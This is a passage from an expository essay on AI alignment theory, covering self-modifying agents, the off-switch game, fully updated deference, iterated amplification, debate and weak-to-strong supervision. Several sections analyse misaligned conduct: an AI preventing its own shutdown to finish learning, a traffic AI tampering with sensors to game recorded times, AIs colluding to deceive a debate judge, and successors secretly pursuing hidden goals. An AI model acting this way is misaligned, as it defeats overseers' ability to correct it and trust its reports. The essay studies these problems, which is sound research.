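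This guarantee, like the algorithm's others, holds only in the long run. It covers later stages of the same algorithm, but not a successor with a new design, and it doesn't ensure that a later version will act well on its beliefs. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a serious problem for the kind of decision-making they study, which relies heavily on an agent's initial beliefs.

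### Recent work on tiling

*Understanding Trust* defines one agent as trusting another if the first would prefer not to modify the second, given the chance. The definition does not involve proof. A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent's earlier stages trust its later ones in this sense, so the agent has no motive to remove the property. Demski and colleagues hope the same mathematics will eventually help answer when people can trust an AI, and when an AI would let people correct it.

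An agent can keep its goal and still want its successor to make decisions differently. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore prefer a successor that wants money just as much but reasons differently about how to get it.

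Demski and colleagues avoid this with *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The agent considers a change that would force it to take a particular action in some later situation.
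2. Making the change is worth exactly as much as taking that action there without being forced. This assumes a fair world, one that rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think.
3. The agent knows that in the later situation it will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility.
4. Forcing one action can't be better than leaving that choice open, so the agent has no reason to make the change.

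The agent doesn't need to know which action its successor will choose. Ann could reason similarly if she owned Deep Blue and could program it to play a move she picked. She would let it choose its own move, because she expects that move to be at least as good as hers.

The theorem covers only changes that fix the agent's response to one situation, whereas a real rewrite could change nearly everything the agent does. It also relies on an assumption the paper itself criticises, that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of Vinge's Principle. Ann may be sure that Deep Blue will find a good move, but she can't say how good without analysing the position.

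A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this assumption. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most some amount ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, it can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. The follow-up also describes an agent whose average error shrinks towards zero as it learns from experience. Without knowing everything in advance, the agent can reach this result only if its choices in different situations are suitably independent, or it settles for less than the best overall policy, or it keeps exploring its surroundings.

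An agent's average error rate can shrink towards zero even if it never stops making serious errors. An agent that made a bad rewrite on attempts 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 10 in its first 100 attempts and 100 in its first 10,000. Its error rate would fall from 10% to 1% and keep falling. But a single bad rewrite may end the series if it produces a successor with a different goal. For a related reason, Demski and colleagues expect even the best theorems of this kind to need some limit on self-modification, because an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is from any finite amount of experience.

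In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should accept only modifications that come with proofs. She argues that progress in software verification and language models makes this approach worth trying again, and that it could provide new ways to organise self-improving systems. If language models can write such proofs easily, a small, simple checker could examine changes that no human engineer has time to read. This could help a great deal with properties that people can state exactly, such as that the program never deletes its records. Löb's theorem would still be an obstacle for an AI that wanted to approve all its successor's future proofs in advance.

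### What a certificate covers

Suppose somebody solved all these problems, and the traffic AI proved that its successor had exactly the same goal. If the city's engineers had written that goal as short *recorded* journey times, the proof would guarantee that the successor was also willing to tamper with the sensors, and it would probably be better at tampering than the original AI.

The AI also wouldn't learn from the proof what it would want after thinking more carefully. An agent that kept its final goals fixed would never find out, since it would treat any change of mind as damage to prevent. The AI's designers could instead give it the goal of doing whatever it would conclude is best after long reflection, which is close to Bostrom's case of an agent with goals about its own goals. The AI could pass this goal on intact and know that each successor would try to work out what that conclusion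 is. But it wouldn't know the conclusion itself, because a weaker agent can't reliably predict this kind of reflective preference.

Today's AI systems can't use these methods to certify even a flawed goal. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent has an exact definition of expected utility, written in the language of set theory, that also contains essentially everything it knows about the world. Whatever goals a language model picked up in training are spread across billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to write them as a formula. Engineers can prove some facts about the network's arithmetic, but to prove that its successor has the same goals, they would first need a precise statement of those goals.

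## Acting when the stronger agent's wishes are unknown

A designer can give an AI the goal of doing whatever long reflection would recommend without knowing what the recommendation would be. The AI doesn't need to know either, provided it can act sensibly while unsure. It could estimate the answer, ask somebody better placed to judge, or stick to actions that will be useful whatever the answer is.

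### Defining an answer that nobody can compute

Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for specifying an AI's values by pointing to a process that would produce them. CEV is an example, but Yudkowsky described its process only in outline. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define one exactly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the core of the construction as a mathematical model of a single human brain and a specified environment to put it in. In full, it works roughly like this:

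1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Specify a simulated environment where this person has practically unlimited time and a computer far more powerful than anyone could build.
3. Let the simulated person think for as long as he likes. At the end he writes down a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a score.
4. Give the AI the goal of making that score as high as possible.

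Nobody could run this program to the end, but it has a definite output, just as π has a definite 87,653rd digit. An AI can therefore assign probabilities to what the person would write, as a logical inductor does to the results of calculations it hasn't finished.

Suppose an AI looks after an empty region of space for Joe, whose improved selves disagreed about puppies and mirrors. The AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the simulated Joe would give 100 points to filling the region with puppies and none to any other use, a 40% chance that he would do the same for mirrors, and a 10% chance that he would give the 100 points to something the AI hasn't thought of. Puppies then have an expected score of 50 and mirrors 40. If leaving the region alone for a century would let a later AI find the right answer, and the delay would reduce the score by 10 points, waiting scores 90. The AI therefore waits,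 even though it hasn't predicted what Joe would conclude.

Christiano claims only that, as far as he knows, this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

One objection is that it may be infeasible to predict the deliberation exactly, and hard to say what would count as a valid approximation without already having another definition of the goal. A possible reply is that the AI doesn't have to approximate anything, because it maximises the expected score given its uncertainty, as a doctor chooses a treatment without knowing exactly what is wrong.

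The reply is correct about the definition, but the difficulty now lies in getting the AI's probabilities right. If one AI gives puppies 60% and another gives mirrors 60%, both are pursuing the same goal, and nobody can run the deliberation to check which estimate is better, whereas a doctor's mistakes come to light when patients fail to recover. An AI that chooses among many plans will also tend to pick one that it overrates. If it compares 1,000 plans of equal merit, and its estimates are typically off by 10 points in either direction, the plan that looks best will look about 32 points better than it is. A well-calibrated AI would correct for this, but to do so it would need to know how large its errors were.

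Christiano's later proposal, in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, requires less of the imagined person, who judges the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds. To judge a world, he might have to become very different from anyone alive today, whereas the actions are more familiar. He also needs to be only as wise as the AI, because the AI couldn't have counted on a benefit that only a wiser mind could foresee. This removes the open-ended demand for more intelligence that made CEV's "thought faster" so hard to predict.

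Either version depends on the deliberation going well. A person who spends a million simulated years in an artificial environment might go mad or talk himself into something monstrous. The AI would still pursue his conclusion, because the definition makes it the AI's goal.

### Asking a principal

An AI may be able to ask its *principal*, the person or agent it acts for, what they want instead of estimating it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an AI has a reason to ask. The robot in their model tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. Once it has thought of an action, it can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

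Suppose the traffic AI is considering closing a street to cars. It estimates a 60% chance that the closure would benefit the city by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would harm the city by 20 points.

| What the AI does | If closing is good (60%) | If closing is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the street | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a principal who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
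| Asks a principal who errs 20% of the time | 8 | −4 | 3.2 |

If the principal gives the wrong answer at rate e, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

Asking the principal is better than stopping as long as the principal's error rate, e, is below 6/14, or about 0.43. The AI therefore gains from asking even a fairly unreliable principal. It doesn't have to predict the answer, only to estimate how often the principal is right.

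Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a human who never errs is at least as good as acting or stopping without asking, whatever the robot believes. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, asking is strictly better. The human's veto is valuable because she uses it only when the action would be bad for her, so the robot can learn something from it that it couldn't learn from a random shutdown.

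The AI's incentive to ask weakens as it grows more confident. If the traffic AI were 95% sure that closing the street was good, acting would be worth 8.5 and asking would be worth 9.5 − 10.5e. It would act without asking if it thought the principal erred more than about 9.5% of the time. Sometimes that is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

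They also consider a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from asking, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions follow her interests closely. The second term is how much value her overruling would lose if she did it at random.

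Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty, which a designer might do so that it always asks, makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Later papers relaxed some of their assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

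In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth points out how much these results assume. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. The margin is so small that a 1.3% chance of Rob confusing Alice's yes with no makes asking the worse choice.

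Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it. An AI with limited computing power can't be sure that it will update correctly, since exact updating is intractable in general. Good's guarantee therefore doesn't cover these AIs, though they could still have good reason to ask in most cases.

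### A principal who is wiser, now or later

The off-switch calculation works best when the principal is the stronger agent. Suppose a small AI model does tasks for a larger one and can't tell which of two drafts the larger one would prefer. If it can ask, and the larger model is usually right about what it wants, the small model should ask. It doesn't need to reproduce the larger model's reasoning. Vinge's Principle doesn't rule this out, because the small model expects a good answer without knowing which answer it will get.

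But e is the rate of error about what the AI is trying to achieve, so intelligence alone doesn't make it low. If the traffic AI wants journeys to be short and its successor wants them to be recorded as short, the successor would approve a plan to tamper with the sensors, however intelligent it is. The traffic AI therefore has to know that they have the same goal before it defers to its successor.

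The case that matters most in alignment is harder, because the AI is supposed to do what people would want if they were wiser, but it can only ask people as they are now. Their error rate may be close to zero on whether Fred wants the diamond, but they may do no better than chance on a question as far beyond present understanding as the code of a friendly AI was beyond Fred's. At e = 0.5, asking about the street would be worth −1, which is less than stopping.

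The kind of error they make also matters. Suppose they reject a fraction r of the good proposals and approve a fraction q of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 6(1 − r) − 8q. This is 0, the same as stopping, if they reject everything unfamiliar, and −2, the same as acting without asking, if they approve everything. If they are cautious, and reject half of the good proposals but approve only a tenth of the bad ones, asking is worth 2.2. So people can usefully supervise an AI without understanding all its good ideas, if they are hard to talk into bad ones. But a much more intelligent AI could be very good at persuading people, which would raise q.

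Another possibility is to ask later. If people now err 40% of the time on some question, asking them is worth 0.4. If ten years of study would cut their errors to 10%, asking them then would be worth 4.6, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 4.2. But a very capable AI might not want to wait, because it might expect to work out what people would say before they finish studying.

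### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to the whole approach. An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to defer to people only while they know something it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

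Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips and gives each of the other theories a 50% chance. Suppose the best the AI could do for the true goal is worth 100, and people left to themselves would achieve 70 on the same scale.

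| What the AI does next | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Makes only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets the programmer switch it off | 70 |
| Prevents the shutdown, finds out which theory is true, then acts | nearly 100 |

If the AI had only the first three choices, it would accept being switched off. The fourth is better by the AI's own standards, but people don't want a world full of paperclips or staples of any colour.

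A designer can't solve this just by making the AI believe that it will never learn the answer from people. According to Arbital, the AI accepts shutdown only because it thinks people's behaviour is connected with the right answer. That connection would also let the AI learn by watching them, and without it the AI has no reason to let them take over.

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze, the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

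Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to the objection in an exchange on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the AI in the example is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every correct theory a probability of zero. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission. It would also have a reason to ask before continuing to observe, since people might object to that too, for example if it uses scarce resources. And if the designers narrowly missed, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, people would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

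Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks for any learning rule people now know how to write, this average will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI people could safely leave in charge, but they still couldn't switch it off.

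According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that it could. Even complete knowledge of how people behave is compatible with very different preferences, so an AI that has "fully updated" will still depend on its designers' assumptions about which human choices are mistakes. The AI may be right to stop deferring if those assumptions are good, but if they are bad, it will stop deferring just when people most need to correct it. Russell's reply works well against the paperclip example, but it doesn't show how designers can get the assumptions right.

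The objection is much weaker when the principal is the stronger agent. A small model that serves a larger one can't learn enough to predict all the larger one's answers, so it always has something to gain by asking. Deference is therefore most stable when a weak AI serves a strong principal, and least stable when a superintelligence serves present-day people. The superintelligence would have reason to ask improved people whose answers it couldn't fully predict, but no such people exist.

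### Learning and changes of value

The claim that an AI would act today on what it expects to conclude tomorrow rests on a rule about beliefs. If X is some statement and the AI will learn one of several pieces of evidence E, then its present probability for X is the average of the probabilities it might have later:

P(X) = Σ P(E) P(X | E)

Suppose the traffic AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the city, on reflection, would count pedestrians' time equally with drivers'. It plans to study the question for a year, and expects to end up either 90% or 10% sure. For these to average 60% when weighted by likelihood, it must think there is a 62.5% chance that it will end up at 90%. If it were certain it would end up at 90%, it should be 90% sure already.

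So a predictor should take expected learning into account immediately. If it knows that nearly everybody who studies a question reaches the same conclusion, and it thinks they do so by discovering something, it should lean towards that conclusion before it has followed their reasoning.

An expected change of values is different. The traffic AI could be certain that an engineer will retrain it next year and that it will then want short recorded times, and still have no reason to want them today.

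Reflective preferences can change for good reasons or because of irrelevant influences. Suppose the man on the train foresees that he will end the journey wanting to visit his brother. He should give the visit more weight now if he expects to change his mind because he will notice a good reason, but he needn't if the cause will be a sentimental film that somebody is watching in the next seat. His future wish is the same in both cases, so to decide whether to adopt it now, he has to judge what will cause it as well as predict it correctly.

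An AI that learns its values from people can confuse evidence of what they want with what they actually want, and it may gain by doing so. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values on new information is selecting its future values. Suppose the traffic AI's goal is to satisfy the preferences recorded in a survey, and drivers are easier to please than pedestrians. The AI would do better by surveying only drivers. If it instead treated the survey as evidence of what the city wants, it would gain nothing by doing this, because it would know that a survey of drivers reveals little about pedestrians.

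Treating people's answers as evidence of what they want doesn't help if the AI can change what they want. Neth notes that Rob's proposals might alter Alice's preferences, and that Rob could have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. An off switch doesn't protect against this, because once her preferences had changed, Alice would be content to leave Rob running.

### Keeping options open

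When nobody yet knows the answer to a question, an AI can try to leave it open. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky wants the AI to do this where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't made. If the AI's predictions of what people would want vary widely for this reason, it should keep options open and wait for people to decide.

The case for keeping people's options open is strongest when one plan lets them do everything another does, and more. If the extra options have no downsides and people choose well, the first plan is at least as good whatever they turn out to want, so an AI can choose it without predicting their preferences. Most choices are harder because each plan makes some things possible and rules out others.

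Researchers sometimes compare such plans using a quantity called *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about in a given number of steps. A person who can get into eight rooms has three bits of empowerment. A helper who unlocks another eight raises this to four bits without needing to know which room the person wants.

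The measure gives every outcome the same weight, so a helper that maximised it would unlock eight broom cupboards rather than one fire exit. Weighting outcomes by importance would require predicting what the person cares about, which the measure was meant to avoid. The helper also counts only outcomes it can tell apart, so it might destroy an option it has no concept of.

People often give up options on purpose, for example by marrying, emigrating or having a child. An AI that always tried to keep their options open would discourage all of these. To avoid this, it would have to protect people's ability to choose while still letting them make choices that limit their later options.

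Some choices can't wait until the stronger agent's wishes are known. Suppose a surgeon has an unconscious patient with an infected leg who will die before he wakes unless the surgeon amputates. The surgeon doesn't know what the patient wants, but amputating leaves him far more options than dying would, so the rule clearly favors it. Now suppose two operations would save his life, but one may cause him to lose his voice and the other the use of his hands. Counting options doesn't help much here, because the better choice depends on facts about the patient, such as whether he is a singer or a pianist.

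Waiting is also worthwhile only if somebody will know more before the options run out. In the example of Joe's empty region, the AI expected a later AI to find the answer. If no one were going to find it, the AI would lose 10 points by waiting and then face the same choice. Inaction can close off options too, as it did in Conitzer's memoir about the humans who left the anthill exactly as it was.

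### Gathering what is useful for almost any goal

An AI could go further and collect things that people will want whatever they decide. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* describes a chef who doesn't know what the other chefs in a restaurant are cooking. Chefs need clean plates, empty counters and money for many different purposes, so this chef avoids using them up and makes more of them available when that is easy.

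In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applies this to competition between AIs. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that people could then divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99% of the total. If the assumption holds, AIs that serve people can secure most of the influence over the long-run future for them without knowing how people will use it.

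However, resources differ in what they are useful for. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* (2016), Taylor imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and that people disagree irreconcilably about which. Each solar panel absorbs one colour or the other. An AI that doesn't know what its user believes can copy the market. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green light, the AI spends 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones.

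Suppose people buy 1,000 panels in total, 600 green and 400 blue, and the user can afford ten. If the user's ten are six green and four blue, the user has 1% of the useful panels whichever colour the sun turns. A correct guess would have given the user a larger share, but this split keeps the share from falling. Taylor suggests the same method for other disagreements, such as how much the distant future matters or which parts of the universe are best to settle. The method works only for kinds of power that others are already acquiring. If nobody else preserves something that people would later value, an AI that copies the market will not preserve it either.

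The symmetry can also fail because an AI that needs neither food nor clean air could gain by poisoning both, and people have no equivalent strategy. In comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that people make mistakes about their own long-term interests, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than an unaligned AI that plans for the long term without interference. If people now care less about the distant future than they would on reflection, AIs that care about it more will gain an advantage over them. Dai thinks people could lose much of what the universe could have offered them as a result.

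Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI told to make money and ensure that its user stays in control of the company and the profits, rather than one that follows narrow instructions such as starting a car company. Such an AI is more competitive, but it has to work out what its user would count as being in control. Christiano says that the relevant preferences are those the user would have on reflection, so the AI still has to extrapolate, though much less than CEV requires. It has to predict whether the user would object to losing the company, but not what the user would finally do with the money.

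An AI gathering power for people behaves just like one gathering it for itself until it is time to hand the power over. If its goal is slightly wrong, people may discover this only once the AI is too powerful for them to correct. The argument about fully updated deference implies that the AI would also have the least reason to listen to them at that point. The chef avoids the problem by leaving the clean plates where the others can reach them. An AI could likewise give people money, knowledge and tools as it acquires them. But then people would have to use them well without the AI's judgement, and some might, as Christiano fears, give their share to an unaligned AI because they mistakenly think it is a good idea.

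## Crossing the gap in small steps and checking each one

Keeping options open only postpones the question of what wiser people would want. Two ideas might help a predictor answer it for an agent far more capable than itself. One is to replace a large gap in ability with many small ones. Fred's helper can't foresee what a vastly improved Fred would conclude, but it might foresee what a slightly improved Fred would conclude, and he might in turn foresee the conclusions of a Fred improved a little further. The other is to judge conclusions instead of predicting them, since someone who could never have worked out an answer may still be able to tell whether it is a good one.

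### A first version that chooses its replacement

Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first version whose main job is to choose its replacement. The programmers would ask it how people would want their wishes to be worked out, not what the future should be like. Or they could simply ask it for a piece of code that humanity wants to run. The answer might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or a way of making laws. The first version has to be good enough to choose an improvement, but its other mistakes matter less because the replacement can correct them.

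This helps if wiser people's methods are easier to predict than their conclusions, as they often are. A patient who has no idea what is wrong with her still knows that she would want a competent doctor to examine her.

The replacement can correct only mistakes that are still reversible, so Yudkowsky wants the first version to avoid steps that can't be undone. One such step would be to give each person's extrapolated wishes a separate domain. If the AI began by considering everyone's wishes together, people could later choose separate domains. But if it started with separate domains, nobody could rewrite the rules for how they interact, and any error in those rules would be permanent. This is another of his reasons for starting with humanity as a whole, although he thinks separate domains might turn out to be right.

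He also accepts that different satisfactory first versions might settle into different final versions, each best by its own standards. This doesn't trouble him as long as the result is a good place to live. But a predictor would then need to know which version the programmers started with, as well as what people are like.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way for people to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for them to judge directly. A person works with the current model, and the two together train the next one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering a question with access to a model M. In outline, the training goes like this:

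1. Start with a model M₀ that can answer simple questions.
2. Give a person a harder question. She breaks it into parts, puts the parts to copies of M₀, and combines their answers.
3. Train a new model, M₁, to give the same answers directly.
4. Replace M₀ with M₁, and repeat with harder questions.

Suppose the question is whether a city should close a street to cars. The person asks one copy how many people walk there, another where the cars would go, and a third what would happen to the shops. Once M₁ has learned to answer the whole question, she can use copies of it to plan a district. Each model only has to match a person helped by copies of the previous one, so nobody has to predict a much stronger agent.

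*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves with a slow search guided by a fast network. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, which improved the next search. The process stops improving the network when the network can no longer learn how searching would change its choices.

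AlphaGo Zero also received an external reward based on who won each game. Christiano and colleagues' method uses no such reward, so if a person and her helpers combine the parts badly, the next model learns the bad answer. In their experiments, the method learned complex behaviour efficiently, but they tested it only in algorithmic environments, where they could tell whether an answer was right.

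Applied to preferences, iterated amplification would estimate what a person would conclude with a great deal of help. This is a kind of extrapolated preference that leaves the person herself unchanged. But she has to divide the question into parts she understands. If the man on the train had never wondered whether he should base his visits on whom he likes, he wouldn't have asked his helpers about it, and the answer might not have included the wish to see his brother.

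### How errors build up

Suppose each step has a 99% chance of keeping a preference intact, whatever happens at the other steps. The chance that the preference is still intact after 50 steps is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the chance at each step is 95%, the chance after 50 steps is about 8%. For a 90% chance after 50 steps, the chance at each step would have to be about 99.8%.

Smaller steps don't necessarily reduce the total risk. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number, so the total falls only if each step becomes less than half as risky.

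These figures assume that a damaged preference stays damaged. Suppose instead that each step has a 5% chance of damaging an intact preference and a 20% chance of repairing a damaged one. Even with such unreliable repair, the chance that the preference is intact settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, as the steps continue, whereas without repair it would fall toward zero.

A damaged preference will be repaired only if somebody notices the damage and wants to repair it. Noticing it takes evidence from outside the series of models, such as from a test with a known answer or from the people whose preference it was. Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity implies that an agent that has acquired the wrong final preference has a reason to keep it. The agent would accept correction more readily if it treated its present preference as an estimate of what somebody else wants.

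*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to check the next. Agent N and human researchers estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not secretly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that when the gaps between agents are small, each agent can do the research needed to align its successor.

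Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers from its errors because later work exposes them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. Researchers can't count on this when they assess a powerful AI, because if they wrongly conclude that it is safe, they may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

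Correcting a reflective preference is even harder, because the change may be an improvement, and the earlier and later versions of Fred may disagree about whether it is.

### Checking an answer

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of 2^67 − 1:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding these numbers by hand was very hard, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon. A checker can therefore be confident in an answer she could not have found herself. The copying argument about Deep Blue doesn't apply to her, because she still needs someone else to find the next answer.

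Some answers are nearly as hard to check as to find. If an AI tells Ann that a queen sacrifice wins a chess game, she has to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on to check the claim. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 729 million ways to play the next six moves.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to reduce this work. Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, in this case Ann. One claims that the sacrifice wins, and the other shows the reply it thinks refutes that claim. The first answers, and they continue until Ann can see for herself who is winning. She has to follow only one line of play, because each debater has a motive to find the other's mistakes. If the sacrifice is sound and both debaters are strong enough, the AI arguing against it will have no reply that works.

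Christiano and Amodei explain in a post about amplification that both methods let people indirectly supervise tasks they can't do or judge themselves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proved guarantees for a version called doubly-efficient debate. The proofs rely on assumptions about how the debaters and the judge behave. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

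A debate about values also has no decisive end like checkmate. Suppose two AIs debate whether the man on the train should visit his brother, with the man as judge. They may be able to settle whether the brother is seriously ill and whether a visit would comfort him. After that, the outcome depends on how much weight the man gives to need, which is the preference they were trying to discover. It may also depend on which argument he hears first.

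Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, which have no clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. If developers train an AI to win people's approval on these tasks, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Checking an answer many times may not help if every checker is a copy of the same model and misses the same errors.

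### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considers a direct check on CEV's conclusions. Before irrevocably starting the AI, the programmers could appoint a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The Judge has to recognise whether something has gone badly wrong, but doesn't have to predict what wiser people would want.

The Judge may stop the process but not steer it. If the programmers could keep revising CEV until they liked the result, they would be choosing the future themselves. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thinks they should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen.

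But Yudkowsky also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had forced every state to treat black people as people. Even abolitionists might be so repelled by interracial marriage that they wondered whether ending slavery had been a good idea. A world shaped by a superintelligence might differ from today's far more than 2000 differed from 1800. He concludes that even a good outcome is guaranteed to include something that would horrify people now.

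If so, the Judge's horror is weak evidence that CEV has failed. Suppose CEV would produce a good outcome in 90 cases out of 100, and the Judge rejects half of the good outcomes and nine of the ten bad ones. Of the 54 outcomes the Judge rejects, 45 are good. But only one of the 46 the Judge approves is bad, so the check reduces the risk of a disaster from 10% to about 2%. Whether that is worth losing half of the good outcomes depends on what happens after a rejection. If the programmers can safely try again, rejecting a good outcome does little harm.

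The Judge would easily reject a solar system of paperclips. Yudkowsky's example of a difficult case is an AI that lets babies grow into super-infants instead of human adults. The Judge sees the weeping parents, reads sophisticated arguments that the AI was right, and has to decide whether to shut it down. Yudkowsky expects that if he wrote down ten questions like this, he wouldn't get them all right.

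Yudkowsky's general rule is not to trust anything until it visibly works better than the person trusting it. So he would want to confirm that the AI was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether an AI of this kind works sensibly. People could test this on faults they had planted or already understood, but they would have no such test for the AI's judgement of the weeping parents.

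Small steps might make the Judge's task easier. Someone from 1800 might have accepted the world of 1810, and someone from 1810 the world of 1820. But if each generation checks only the next, the checks limit how far values move at each step, not where they end up. If every generation accepted a shift of up to 2% of the distance between its values and their opposite, 50 generations could end up with the opposite of the values they started with. The result could be great moral progress or something monstrous, and each generation would have approved the next one's values.

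### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers have measured how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, starting with tasks that have known answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model from the GPT-4 family on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the same family on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model could have learned just to copy the smaller one. But it had already learned a great deal from its earlier training, so the labels might only have had to show it which task to do.

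They measured the result by the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the large model achieves when researchers train it on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the best score is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when it was small, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. They did worst at *reward modelling*, the task closest to predicting what somebody wants, where they had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap was fairly small.

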